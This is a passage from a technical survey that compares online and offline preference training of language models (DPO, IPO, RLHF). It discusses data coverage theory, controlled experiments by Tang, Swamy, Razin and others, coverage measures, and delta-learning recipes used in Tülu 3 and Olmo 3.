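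Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM on pairs written by a different model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Aya. They report a sharp contrast with the results from EuroLLM's own responses, but when they trained on all seven languages together, the average gain was 0.4 points with EuroLLM's responses and 0.2 with Aya's. Training on EuroLLM's responses gave better results in five languages and worse results in two. Aya was also the smaller model, and it generated its responses at a much lower sampling temperature, which makes them less varied. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the source, quality or variety of the responses caused the difference.

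### Compute, labellers and judges

Comparisons at equal numbers of training steps don't count the compute used to generate text. This compute is modest for HyPO on summarisation, where responses have at most 53 tokens, but much larger in Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, where they can have 2,048. Offline training can also require a lot of generation. For *CROCO*, the model generated 1.28 million responses per language before DPO began. None of these experiments compares the methods at equal total compute. The semi-online approach reduces waiting, because many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues.

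The quality of the labels can matter more than whether the responses are fresh. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images, using only pairs of its own responses. Its average score on three benchmarks fell from 81.1 to 75.8 when outcomes alone determined the preferences, but rose from 81.1 to 82.7 when a judge scored each response against a checklist written for that question. Outcome labels had worked well in mathematics for Lanchantin and colleagues, so the value of these labels depends on the task.

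The judge can also bias the comparison. Online training fits the reward model's preferences more closely than offline training does, so it benefits more from a judge with similar preferences. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, responses grew longer during online training because the reward model scored longer responses higher. The researchers selected checkpoints by a length-adjusted score from that same reward model, and their benchmarks also correct for length, but these corrections may miss other preferences that the reward model and the judge share.

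The *CROCO* results allow a rough check, although they compare trained models with their starting points rather than online with offline training. The reward model was a fine-tuned Qwen model, and one of the two judges was also a Qwen model. The other was Magistral, from the French company Mistral. The table shows how far the trained models' average win rate over seven languages exceeded 50%:

| Model | Qwen judge | Magistral judge |
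|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM, 9 billion | 6.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Aya, 3 billion | 11.0 points | 1.8 points |

Zhang and colleagues question Magistral's ability to judge in several languages, and it was less accurate on a separate multilingual test, at 78.9% compared with 90.8%. If the extra errors were random, they would shrink each lead by about 30%. That would account for the drop with EuroLLM, but it would leave Aya with a lead of nearly eight points, far more than the 1.8 measured with Magistral. A preference shared by the two Qwen models could explain the rest of Aya's drop.

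## Experiments and theories that test coverage against other explanations

RLHF and on-policy DPO often beat offline training even when all their labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons. Poor coverage in the offline data could explain this, but the methods usually differ in other ways too, such as their loss functions. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed most of these differences and tested five explanations for the gap. Two theories from 2025 instead explain the gap by how hard it is to learn a policy compared with a reward.

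### The same loss with two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues used four public preference datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For each one they did the following:

1. Train an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the original labels, to stand in for human annotators.
2. Relabel every pair in the dataset with the golden model.
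3. For the offline run, train a 770-million-parameter T5 policy on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss.
4. For the online run, train a 770-million-parameter proxy preference model on the same relabelled pairs. The policy then writes two new responses to each prompt, the proxy picks the winner, and training applies the same IPO loss.

The online run therefore gets no information about the golden model's preferences that the offline run lacks. The golden model judged every trained policy against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts.

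Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, because runs move away from it at different speeds. On all four datasets, win rates rose with KL and then fell, the usual over-optimisation pattern. The online policy generally won more often at the same KL, and its peak win rate was higher on every dataset, with larger leads on summarisation and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, since their results pooled several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs used one setting.

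If one method leads another at equal KL, total drift from the reference can't explain the whole gap. Where the policies drift could still contribute, because two policies with the same KL can differ greatly in how much they overproduce a few rare responses.

### Giving the online run's data to an offline learner

To test coverage, Tang and colleagues saved all the data the online run generated: 4,000 batches of 32 prompts, each prompt with two responses and the proxy's choice between them. An offline learner that starts from the same weights and trains on these batches in the original order reproduces the online run, except for small numerical differences between machines. They then shuffled the saved data and trained offline on it.

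Training on the shuffled data, which contained the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, barely improved on ordinary offline training overall, so most of the gap between offline and online training remained. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled run came close to the online one. Light shuffling did not hurt performance on any dataset, and performance dropped only when the order was heavily disturbed. This agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' later finding that samples can be a few steps old.

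More varied responses are therefore not enough to produce the online gain. Nor are the proxy's labels, since the shuffled data had those too.

This test does not contradict the coverage theorems. Suppose the online policy changed little over the last tenth of its run. Then a tenth of the shuffled pairs come from a policy close to the final one, so the coverage coefficient for the final policy is at most about 10. This is excellent single-policy coverage of a policy known to be good. But IPO has no pessimism, and without pessimism the guarantees require coverage of every policy that training might select, including ones that favour responses the online run never produced. The negative theorems are also worst-case results, which prove that poor coverage allows failure on some problem but not that better coverage will improve a particular run.

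Coverage alone cannot explain why shuffling the data does harm, because a coverage coefficient describes a whole dataset and is the same in any order. A learner that fully minimised the loss on the saved data would also reach the same solution in any order. Kim and colleagues explain why later batches are more informative, but a learner that satisfied their assumptions could do at least as well by fitting all the batches together. The harm from shuffling must therefore involve how gradient training proceeds through the data, which these theorems do not model.

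### Response quality, accuracy, loss and size

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training suffers because the dataset's responses are mediocre. They had the final online policies write both responses in every pair and the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting policy. The data covered a strong policy perfectly, with a coverage coefficient of 1, yet training ended far below that policy. The pairs contained few responses like those the starting policy writes, so they gave little guidance on how to change it.

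Online training might also do better because the proxy is better than the policy at telling good responses from bad. The proxy did reach 70–90% accuracy on its training pairs, while the implicit rewards of offline policies peaked at about 70%. But among the offline checkpoints, accuracy had little relation to win rate, and online policies wrote better responses even though they ranked the dataset's pairs no better than chance. This correlation is little evidence about whether an accurate labeller matters for online training. The shuffled run is more informative because it used the proxy's labels and still fell short.

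The contrastive losses of IPO and DPO could also explain why offline training does worse, because they let a winner's probability fall. This happened in every run, most sharply offline. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the winner of each pair, online training still did better, except on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, training on the shuffled data closely matched the online run, so coverage can account for the gap. This is likely because supervised training raises the probability of responses in the data, while a contrastive loss can also move probability towards responses that are not in the data.

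Finally, they increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters and kept the proxy the same size. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training shrank slowly, while the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data shrank much faster on two of three tasks. The shuffled data may therefore have failed partly because the models were small, and even 11 billion parameters is small by current standards.

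### Data close to the starting policy

One change to the offline data did matter. Tang and colleagues compared four sources of response pairs, all labelled by the golden model:

| Who wrote the two responses | Close to the starting policy? | Offline result |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both | Good |
| Starting policy and online policy at step 800 | One | Good |
| Online policy at steps 800 and 4,000 | Neither | Poor |
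| Online policy at step 4,000, twice | Neither | Poor |

The original dataset counts as close to the starting policy because supervised fine-tuning had trained that policy on both the winning and losing responses. A larger difference in quality between the two responses in a pair did not help unless one of them came from near the starting policy. Neither of the two good sources was consistently better.

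This result favours a specific form of the coverage account, in which offline data should cover the region around the reference policy, where training begins. KL-ball coverage concerns the same region. Covering distant good responses did little when the data did not also cover this region.

### When online and offline training must agree

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a reward model cannot contain more information about preferences than its training data. They prove that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it gives the same result as training the policy directly on the preference data.

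Suppose the reward model can represent the functions log π(y|x) for policies π in the policy class, and no others. Fitting a reward then uses the same set of functions and the same loss as fitting a policy directly, so the best-fitting reward is log π̂, where π̂ is the best-fitting policy. Maximising this reward plus an entropy bonus is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π̂), which gives π̂ again. The version with a reference policy also requires the policy class to contain the best-fitting policies among all possible policies.

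The theorem holds for any dataset, however poor its coverage. It is still consistent with the separation between DPO and RLHF that Song and colleagues proved, because they bound the learned reward, which makes the reward class smaller than the class of implicit rewards.

Since real training does show a gap between online and offline methods, some assumption must fail. Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, and that for many tasks judging a response is simpler than writing one. The reward model quickly learns a simple rule that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only policies that are optimal for simple rules, a much smaller set than offline training must search.

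A small example shows why a policy can be harder to learn than a reward model. A correct response earns a reward of 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and β is 1. Under the reference policy, responses that start with token A end up correct 10% of the time, and those that start with B 50% of the time. A reward model only has to recognise correct responses, whereas the best policy raises the odds of B relative to A by a factor of 1.59, which depends on how the reference policy would continue after each token.

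### The summarisation tests

The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* use Pythia models and the TL;DR dataset, with the DPO loss throughout. For the online runs, the starting policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a learned reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst as a preference pair. All sampling took place before training, so each online run used one round of on-policy data. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with human ones, and the win rates are averages over three seeds.

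| Training | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| One round on the supervised model's samples | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then one round on its own samples | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Coverage might explain the gap, because the TL;DR comparisons came from many different policies, whereas the online pairs came from the starting policy. More gradient steps don't explain it.

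Another experiment, at 1.4 billion parameters, removed this difference by using the supervised model to generate all the offline pairs, which GPT-4o then labelled. Offline DPO reached a 56.8% win rate, compared with 58.8% for one round of online training on samples ranked by the reward model. This cut the online lead from 6.4 points to 2.0. The coverage explanation predicts a smaller lead, whereas the relative difficulty of judging and writing summaries had not changed and so doesn't explain the drop. GPT-4o also judged the results, which may have helped offline DPO more than online training, because offline DPO learned directly from GPT-4o's labels. A round of online training after offline DPO still raised the win rate to 65.2%. Both explanations allow for that gain, because the new samples came from an improved policy.

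Swamy and colleagues reject weak regularisation as the full explanation, partly because their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This argument is weak because the DPO loss restrains a policy only through the responses it trains on. The same loss can therefore restrain the policy better when those responses come from the starting policy.

Their measurements of reward accuracy are stronger evidence for a cause other than coverage. On held-out comparisons, the validation likelihood at 1.4 billion parameters was 0.593 for a separate reward model and 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. The held-out pairs came from the same distribution as the training pairs, so the coverage coefficient is 1 and cannot explain the difference. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found the same pattern when it compared offline and iterative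 DPO starting from the same data. The separate model matched the true preference probabilities more closely, and the paper proposes training the policy to imitate that model.

If the theory is right, the online gain should vanish on tasks where judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

- For two-word summaries, a round of online training after offline DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with a rise from 49.7% to 59.3% for full summaries.
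- For summaries scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words they share in order with a human summary that the model can't see, the same procedure changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

Both results match the prediction, but both tasks also change coverage. Two-word summaries had at most 5 tokens and full ones at most 53. If training makes each token at most twice as probable, the density ratio for a whole response is at most 32 in the short task and about 9 × 10^15 in the long one. In the ROUGE-L task, the offline pairs came from the supervised model, so a coverage account would also predict little gain from sampling again. Poor labels are another possible explanation there, because the reward model had to predict overlap with a text it was not given.

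The premise that judging is simpler than generating has better support. When reward models picked the best of up to 25 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one.

### Judging without being able to generate

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit reward can be accurate without the policy being a capable generator. They therefore dispute the step in this argument that attributes the inaccuracy of DPO's implicit reward to the policy also having to learn to generate. In their result, an implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A model that starts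 with a one-in-a-billion chance of a correct response can therefore rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still produce a correct one only about twice in 100,000 attempts.

One experiment tested the claim that harder generation makes implicit rewards less accurate. It used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model learned from pairs of one valid and one invalid route. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, even though the model never generated a valid route. The result undermines the claim, but does not settle whether two-stage training produces better policies for other reasons.

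Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their sensitivity to wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, so paraphrases tend to get similar scores. The implicit reward is a sum of token log probabilities, and raising the probability of one word lowers that of its alternatives, including synonyms. They trained both kinds of reward on four ways of agreeing and four ways of disagreeing with a statement, then tested them on paraphrases of those answers. The separate reward models ranked every pair of paraphrases correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. After training on general chat data, however, implicit rewards did as well as separate reward models or better on mathematics and code.

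This explanation overlaps with feature coverage. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed internal representations, Razin and colleagues prove that training never changes the implicit reward gap between two tokens absent from the data, while a separate reward model can learn to rank them. Whether a dataset covers enough therefore depends on the model trained on it, because the same comparisons cover the feature directions needed for the separate reward model but miss some needed for the implicit reward.

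### Models that cannot express the answer

Shi and colleagues drop the assumption that the model classes contain the right answer. They suppose unlimited preference data and exact training, so any remaining gap comes from what the models can express.

| Reward class contains r\* | Policy class contains π\* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach π\* |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may not |
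| No | Yes | DPO reaches π\*; RLHF may not |
| No | No | Either can win, but they tie if the two classes are equivalent |

When both classes are inadequate but equivalent, on-policy DPO with new preference labels can beat both methods. No extra coverage is necessary for that, as the second section's example from Gopalan and colleagues can illustrate. It has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference policy and a trained policy with only one parameter. With β at 1 and unlimited labels, the methods end up here:

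| Method | Probability of the best response | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, pairs from the reference | 48% | 2.11 |
| DPO, pairs from the current policy | 63% | 2.15 |
| RLHF with the exact reward | 66% | 2.15 |

One parameter cannot match all three reward gaps, so DPO compromises between them. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this compromise weights each pair by its frequency in the data. On-policy sampling shifts weight towards responses that the policy now produces, which improves the compromise even though the original data already covered every response. However, Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which on-policy DPO does not improve on offline DPO, even with a sampler designed to imitate RLHF's objective.

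They also argue that policies are more likely than reward models to be inadequate. At every token the policy has to account for how the reference policy would finish the response, as in the example with tokens A and B. The same complication increases the amount of data needed. Suppose that the true reward depends on only k of d features. The best policy's token weights also include expected future rewards, and these generally involve all d features. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which, with n comparisons and up to constants and minor factors, the squared error in predicted reward gaps is

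- at most √(k log d / n) for a reward model trained to look for sparse solutions, and
- at least d/n for DPO.

With d = 10,000, k = 5 and 100,000 comparisons, these values are 0.02 and 0.1. The bounds cross at about 2 million comparisons, after which they no longer show that the reward model has an advantage. Both errors are averages over the training comparisons, so the difference does not depend on coverage.

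To test the theory, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, and treated another model's score as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. Online DPO won when they trained the whole policy and gave RLHF a weak reward model. DPO sampled from its current policy in both cases, so stale data can't explain why it did worse with frozen layers. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards, and their advantage was clearer when data was scarce. These results support the direction of the theory's predictions, but the models are small and the handicaps artificial, so they don't show how much of the gap between RLHF and DPO in ordinary training the theory explains.

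### Experiments that could separate the explanations

An experiment could distinguish coverage from the account of Swamy and colleagues by varying the source of the offline pairs separately from the task. With response length and the number of labels fixed, coverage predicts that the online gain shrinks when the starting policy writes the offline pairs, whatever the task, while Swamy and colleagues' account predicts that the gain depends on how much harder generating is than judging, whoever wrote the pairs. The experiment with GPT-4o labels comes closest to varying only the source, and its 2.0-point gap favours coverage for the first round of training. Varying the task requires tasks that differ in the difficulty of generating but not in length. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports controlled experiments with invented facts in which models were better at verifying than at generating only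 within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. An experimenter could therefore create such tasks by varying exposure while keeping the prompts and answer lengths the same, which none of the preference-training experiments above did.

The misspecification and coverage explanations predict different effects from changing how often each pair appears in the training data. Suppose every pair from a fixed set of responses to each prompt is labeled many times, and one policy is trained on equal numbers of each pair and another on very unequal numbers. The two policies should end up nearly the same if the policy class can express the best policy and training fits the data fully, but an inadequate policy class would make them differ. Gopalan and colleagues prove that such a difference occurs in their three-response problem. Their evidence from language models is indirect. AuxDPO,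 a version of DPO with extra adjustable terms for rewards that the policy can't express, consistently beat ordinary DPO.

Tang and colleagues also varied model size while using the same kind of shuffled data. A larger policy class doesn't improve single-policy coverage, and it can only increase the number of policies that global coverage has to include. However, it can fit more reward gaps at once, so misspecification predicts the narrowing they observed. Larger models may also be easier to optimise, and these runs used smaller batches and fewer steps. Training each model on the shuffled data until its loss stopped falling would help distinguish a limit on what the policy can express from a failure of optimisation.

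## Coverage in real language models and published training recipes

Most of the guarantees so far depend on density ratios between whole responses. With three possible responses, we can read these ratios off a table, but in real text, small differences at each token multiply into enormous ratios. Researchers have proposed measures that are easier to use, and some experiments have tested whether these measures predict the results of later training. Published training recipes use other methods to select preference data, and in one successful recipe, both responses in every pair come from outside models.

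### Small differences over long responses

Suppose a target policy gives every token of a 200-token response 10% more probability than the reference policy does. The density ratio for the whole response is 1.1^200, or about 1.9 × 10^8. For a response of 2,000 tokens, a 1% increase per token produces a ratio of about 4.4 × 10^8. A guarantee that grows with the largest ratio would require an impossible amount of data in both cases.

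The largest ratio can also be very unrepresentative. Suppose there are two possible tokens at every step. The reference gives each a probability of 50%, and the target gives them 55% and 45%. The response made up entirely of favoured tokens has the ratio of 1.9 × 10^8, but the target writes it only about once in 10^52 attempts. Other measures make the same two policies look much closer:

| Measure | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
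|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 1.9 × 10^8 | about 10^83 |
| Average density ratio over the target's responses | 7.3 | 4.4 × 10^8 |
| KL divergence of the target from the reference | 1.0 nats | 10 nats |
| Share of the target's responses that are at least 100 times rarer under the reference | 0.6% | 88% |

At 200 tokens, only the largest ratio suggests a serious problem. At 2,000 tokens, all four measures are poor because the policies differ at every step. Reasoning models often write responses longer than 2,000 tokens.

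### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the quantity in the last row of the table for any threshold N and call it the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability, for y drawn from π, that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N.

Here π is the distribution whose responses we want, and π̂ is the model that must produce them. The profile describes how well best-of-N works, where a developer draws N responses from π̂ and keeps the best one. If a good response is 20 times rarer under π̂ than under π, 100 draws will probably make up for it, but if it is a million times rarer, they will not. Chen and colleagues prove that with on the order of N draws, the success rate falls below π's by about Cov_N in the worst case.

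A low KL divergence implies a good profile, but the link is weak. Their bound is

Cov_N ≤ KL(π ‖ π̂) / log(N/e),

which gives 28% in the 200-token example with N at 100, where the true value is 0.6%. To bring the shortfall down to 10%, a developer relying on the KL divergence would plan for tens of thousands of draws. According to the profile, about 17 would do, ignoring constants.

KL can also grow with length while the profile stays the same. Suppose a model matches the target except on 1% of responses, where it gives every token too little probability by a factor of 1.1. The KL divergence is about 0.18 nats at 200 tokens and 1.9 nats at 2,000, but the model gives too little probability to the same 1% of responses at both lengths. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the final KL grew in proportion to the length of the problem, but the profile did not change.

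In another run on graph reasoning, KL improved throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. KL and the coverage profile predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but the coverage profile did better for large N. These results apply to searching through a model's samples and don't show what happens when the model is trained further. Chen and colleagues describe the connection between coverage and reinforcement learning as less well understood.

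The profile has two drawbacks for preference fine-tuning. Computing it requires the target's probabilities, which a developer has only in special cases, such as when the target is another model whose probabilities are available. It also ignores bad responses that the target never gives. In the first section's example of the evasive answer, the profile is perfect for any N above 1.01, but training with a small β still produced that answer most of the time.

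### Measures that need only samples and model probabilities

When a program can check answers, a developer can draw k responses to a problem and record whether any is correct. This measure, pass@k, doesn't require target probabilities. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 27%. If all 64 attempts at a problem fail, the success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. A model can also guess a short answer without sound reasoning, so Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, recommends inspecting a sample of the apparent successes. Open-ended chat has no such checker, so a developer would have to rely on a reward model, which can also be wrong.

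Another option is to compare the average log probability per token that the model gives to the dataset's responses with the average it gives to its own. A large gap means the model is unlikely to write responses like those in the dataset. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for models that describe images, defines a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small fixed threshold. This threshold penalises long responses, whose total probability is tiny even if every token is likely. The paper's filter for training pairs is more sensible because it uses perplexity, which averages over tokens. The filter also requires the gap in log probability between the winner and the loser to fall within a set range.

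Coverage depends on how often the dataset's source would write the model's responses, which outside developers often can't compute. A small gap in average log probability doesn't establish coverage, because a dataset with a thousand copies of one bland reply would also show a small gap and cover almost nothing else.

*P²-DPO* also argues that DPO can't learn from a winning response that the reference almost never produces, because the implicit reward becomes infinite and the gradient vanishes. This argument is wrong for ordinary training, where the trained policy starts out equal to the reference, so the implicit reward starts at zero however rare the response is. If outside responses make poor training data, there must be another reason.

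Feature coverage is closer to what a reward model needs. A developer could record the network's internal representation of each response, take the difference within every pair, and check whether these differences span the directions in which the model's own responses differ. But a representation has thousands of dimensions, many of them irrelevant to quality. Razin and colleagues also found that a separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward can need different data, so each would require its own check.

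### Changing a behaviour's starting probability

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if that behaviour is sometimes rewarded. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a behaviour's starting probability matters by changing it directly. They made one version of each model more likely to write a chosen line from a film and another version almost incapable of writing it, then rewarded all versions only for writing the line exactly. The table shows how often each version wrote the line before and after training.

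| Model | Suppressed | Unmodified | Boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% → 0% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 8.0% → 92.5% |

Every version that started at 3.5% or above reached at least 92%, and no version that started below 0.5% got past 10%. Clay and colleagues describe the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as failing entirely, though its rate rose twentyfold. Because they changed the starting probability themselves, their results are better evidence of cause than a correlation across models would be. But suppressing the line may have damaged the models in other ways, so the boosted versions are a cleaner comparison.

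Training with a reward only for the correct answer also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate on a competition mathematics problem, but only from 3.9% to 10.2% of attempts. Qwen2-7B started at nearly the same rate on the film line and reached 99.9%, so the starting probability alone doesn't determine the outcome.

When a language model also gave credit for correct intermediate steps, the success rate on the mathematics problem rose from 3.9% to 92.2%. Partial credit can therefore lead a model to a solution it rarely completes by chance. The suppressed version earned more partial credit during training but still never reached the answer.

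Qu measured pass@64 before GRPO training and checked whether it predicted the gains. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the string and adding three to its first digit, and had to apply sequences of two to four operations. Qu varied the supervised training to create 18 checkpoints, then trained each with GRPO, rewarding only fully correct solutions. Nine checkpoints had solved at least one of 150 held-out problems in 64 attempts before GRPO, and all nine improved. Of the nine that had solved none, eight stayed at zero.

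The exception was a version of Gemma-3-1B that had mastered both operations but never solved a held-out sequence before training. Its average success rate after training was 48%. Before training, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough for reinforcement learning to start. A developer who wants to predict whether training will work should therefore measure success on the training prompts as well as on the benchmark.

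Both sets of experiments used rewards from a checker or a grader rather than preference comparisons, but part of the argument carries over to preferences. If a model succeeds 0.48% of the time, only about one in 100 pairs of its responses contains one success and one failure. However, an annotator can also prefer the better of two failures, which works more like partial credit. Preference training might therefore succeed from a lower starting probability than training on correct answers alone, though neither paper tested this.

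### Where developers get their preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning before preference training can enable behaviours the model would not have produced before. Zhao and colleagues call this support expansion. They classify offline preference training mostly as reshaping, which changes the balance among responses the model can already produce. The developer then has to decide which responses to compare.

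Meta kept collecting new comparisons as it trained its Llama models. The *Llama 2* report (2023) says that annotators compared new responses in weekly batches, and that Meta gathered comparisons from the latest chat model before each new round of training so that the reward model would stay accurate on the responses it had to score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds that used DPO, mainly on the most recent comparisons, which came from the best models of earlier rounds. This practice matches the recommendation from the theory of improving coverage, but neither report compares it with collecting the same number of labels on an early model's responses.

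For Tülu 3, a family of open models from 2024, the Allen Institute for AI started with 271,000 prompts and collected responses from both the supervised version of Tülu and a pool of outside models, some with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the responses, and each pair matched the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. The developers found that including the model's own responses gave better results than using outside models alone, which agrees with most of the controlled experiments on fresh responses.

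Outside responses can still help or hurt, depending on the dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained the supervised version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, with DPO on several existing datasets. On nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, the Tülu 3 data raised every score, while UltraFeedback lowered eight. For example, SmolLM3's TruthfulQA score was 52.1 before DPO, 60.3 after training on the Tülu 3 data and 49.2 after training on UltraFeedback. The datasets also differ in prompts, size and labels, so the results don't show which property mattered.

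### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker outside model

The simplest recipe uses neither the model's own responses nor a judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) pair a response from a small outside model with one from an even smaller model, and label the larger model's response as the winner. They hypothesize that the difference in quality, or delta, can be enough for learning even if the model being trained could write a better response than either.

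The researchers kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter supervised model, and replaced only the preference pairs. The table gives the average score over 11 benchmarks after DPO.

| Preference pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

The best recipe matched the Tülu data, although the model that wrote its winning responses scored only 57.5. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. The labels were not unusually good. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of them, and relabelling the same pairs with GPT-4o gave an average score of 62.9. The recipe also raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's own preference data raised it to 54.8.

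Imitation of the preferred responses can't explain the gains. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues removed the stronger models' responses from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Supervised training on the preferred responses lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues tested what DPO learns from such pairs by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer responses with three bold section headings over responses with two. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per response. Supervised training on the three-heading responses reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO increased it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. When the two responses had equal numbers of headings, the average hardly changed. DPO had extrapolated the difference between the responses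 far beyond the data, which is useful if that difference reflects real quality but harmful if it is only a stylistic habit.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the test to reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter one, without checking any answers. The trained model did about as well as one trained on correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. They then tried every combination of correct and incorrect answers in pairs from a single smaller Nemotron model. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when an incorrect solution was preferred to a correct one.

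Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. The gains are small enough that some of them could also come from just training on this kind of text. Geng and colleagues controlled for this better. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses over a smaller model's, its average score rose by 0.4 points, and when they reversed the preference in the same pairs, it fell by 0.7.

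### Why two weak models can improve a stronger one

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and a model is more accurate the closer its direction is to the true one. Training on the pairs moves the student along

(stronger teacher's direction) − (weaker teacher's direction).

Since the stronger teacher is closer to the truth, this difference has a positive component in the true direction. It also contains the teachers' errors, but these do little damage at first because they are nearly unrelated to the student's errors when there are many dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy, the proof covers at least 90% of teacher pairs once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

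The guaranteed gain can be tiny, however. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, exact training raises the student's accuracy from 80% to at most 80.2%. Training too long lowers it to 57%, because the student eventually points along the difference between the teachers. If the teachers make the same kind of error, most of it cancels in the subtraction, and the student can reach 87%. This may be one reason to take both responses from the same model family, whose members probably share many mistakes.

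The theorem concerns yes-or-no classification with inputs that vary equally in every direction, so it assumes excellent feature coverage. Real prompts and responses may not provide that coverage.

### Use in Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

The Allen Institute adopted the method for its next generation of models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose preference data pairs a response from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B. More supervised training on the larger model's responses made the Olmo model worse, so the developers looked for another way to use those responses. They could not easily repeat the Tülu recipe because few open models at the time revealed their reasoning. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter version after each training stage, ending with reinforcement learning (RL).

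| Benchmark | Supervised training | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

DPO on outside pairs produced most of the total gain on the first three benchmarks and small losses on the other two. The developers found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after supervised training. They had to stop DPO early to get good results, as the logistic regression example would suggest.

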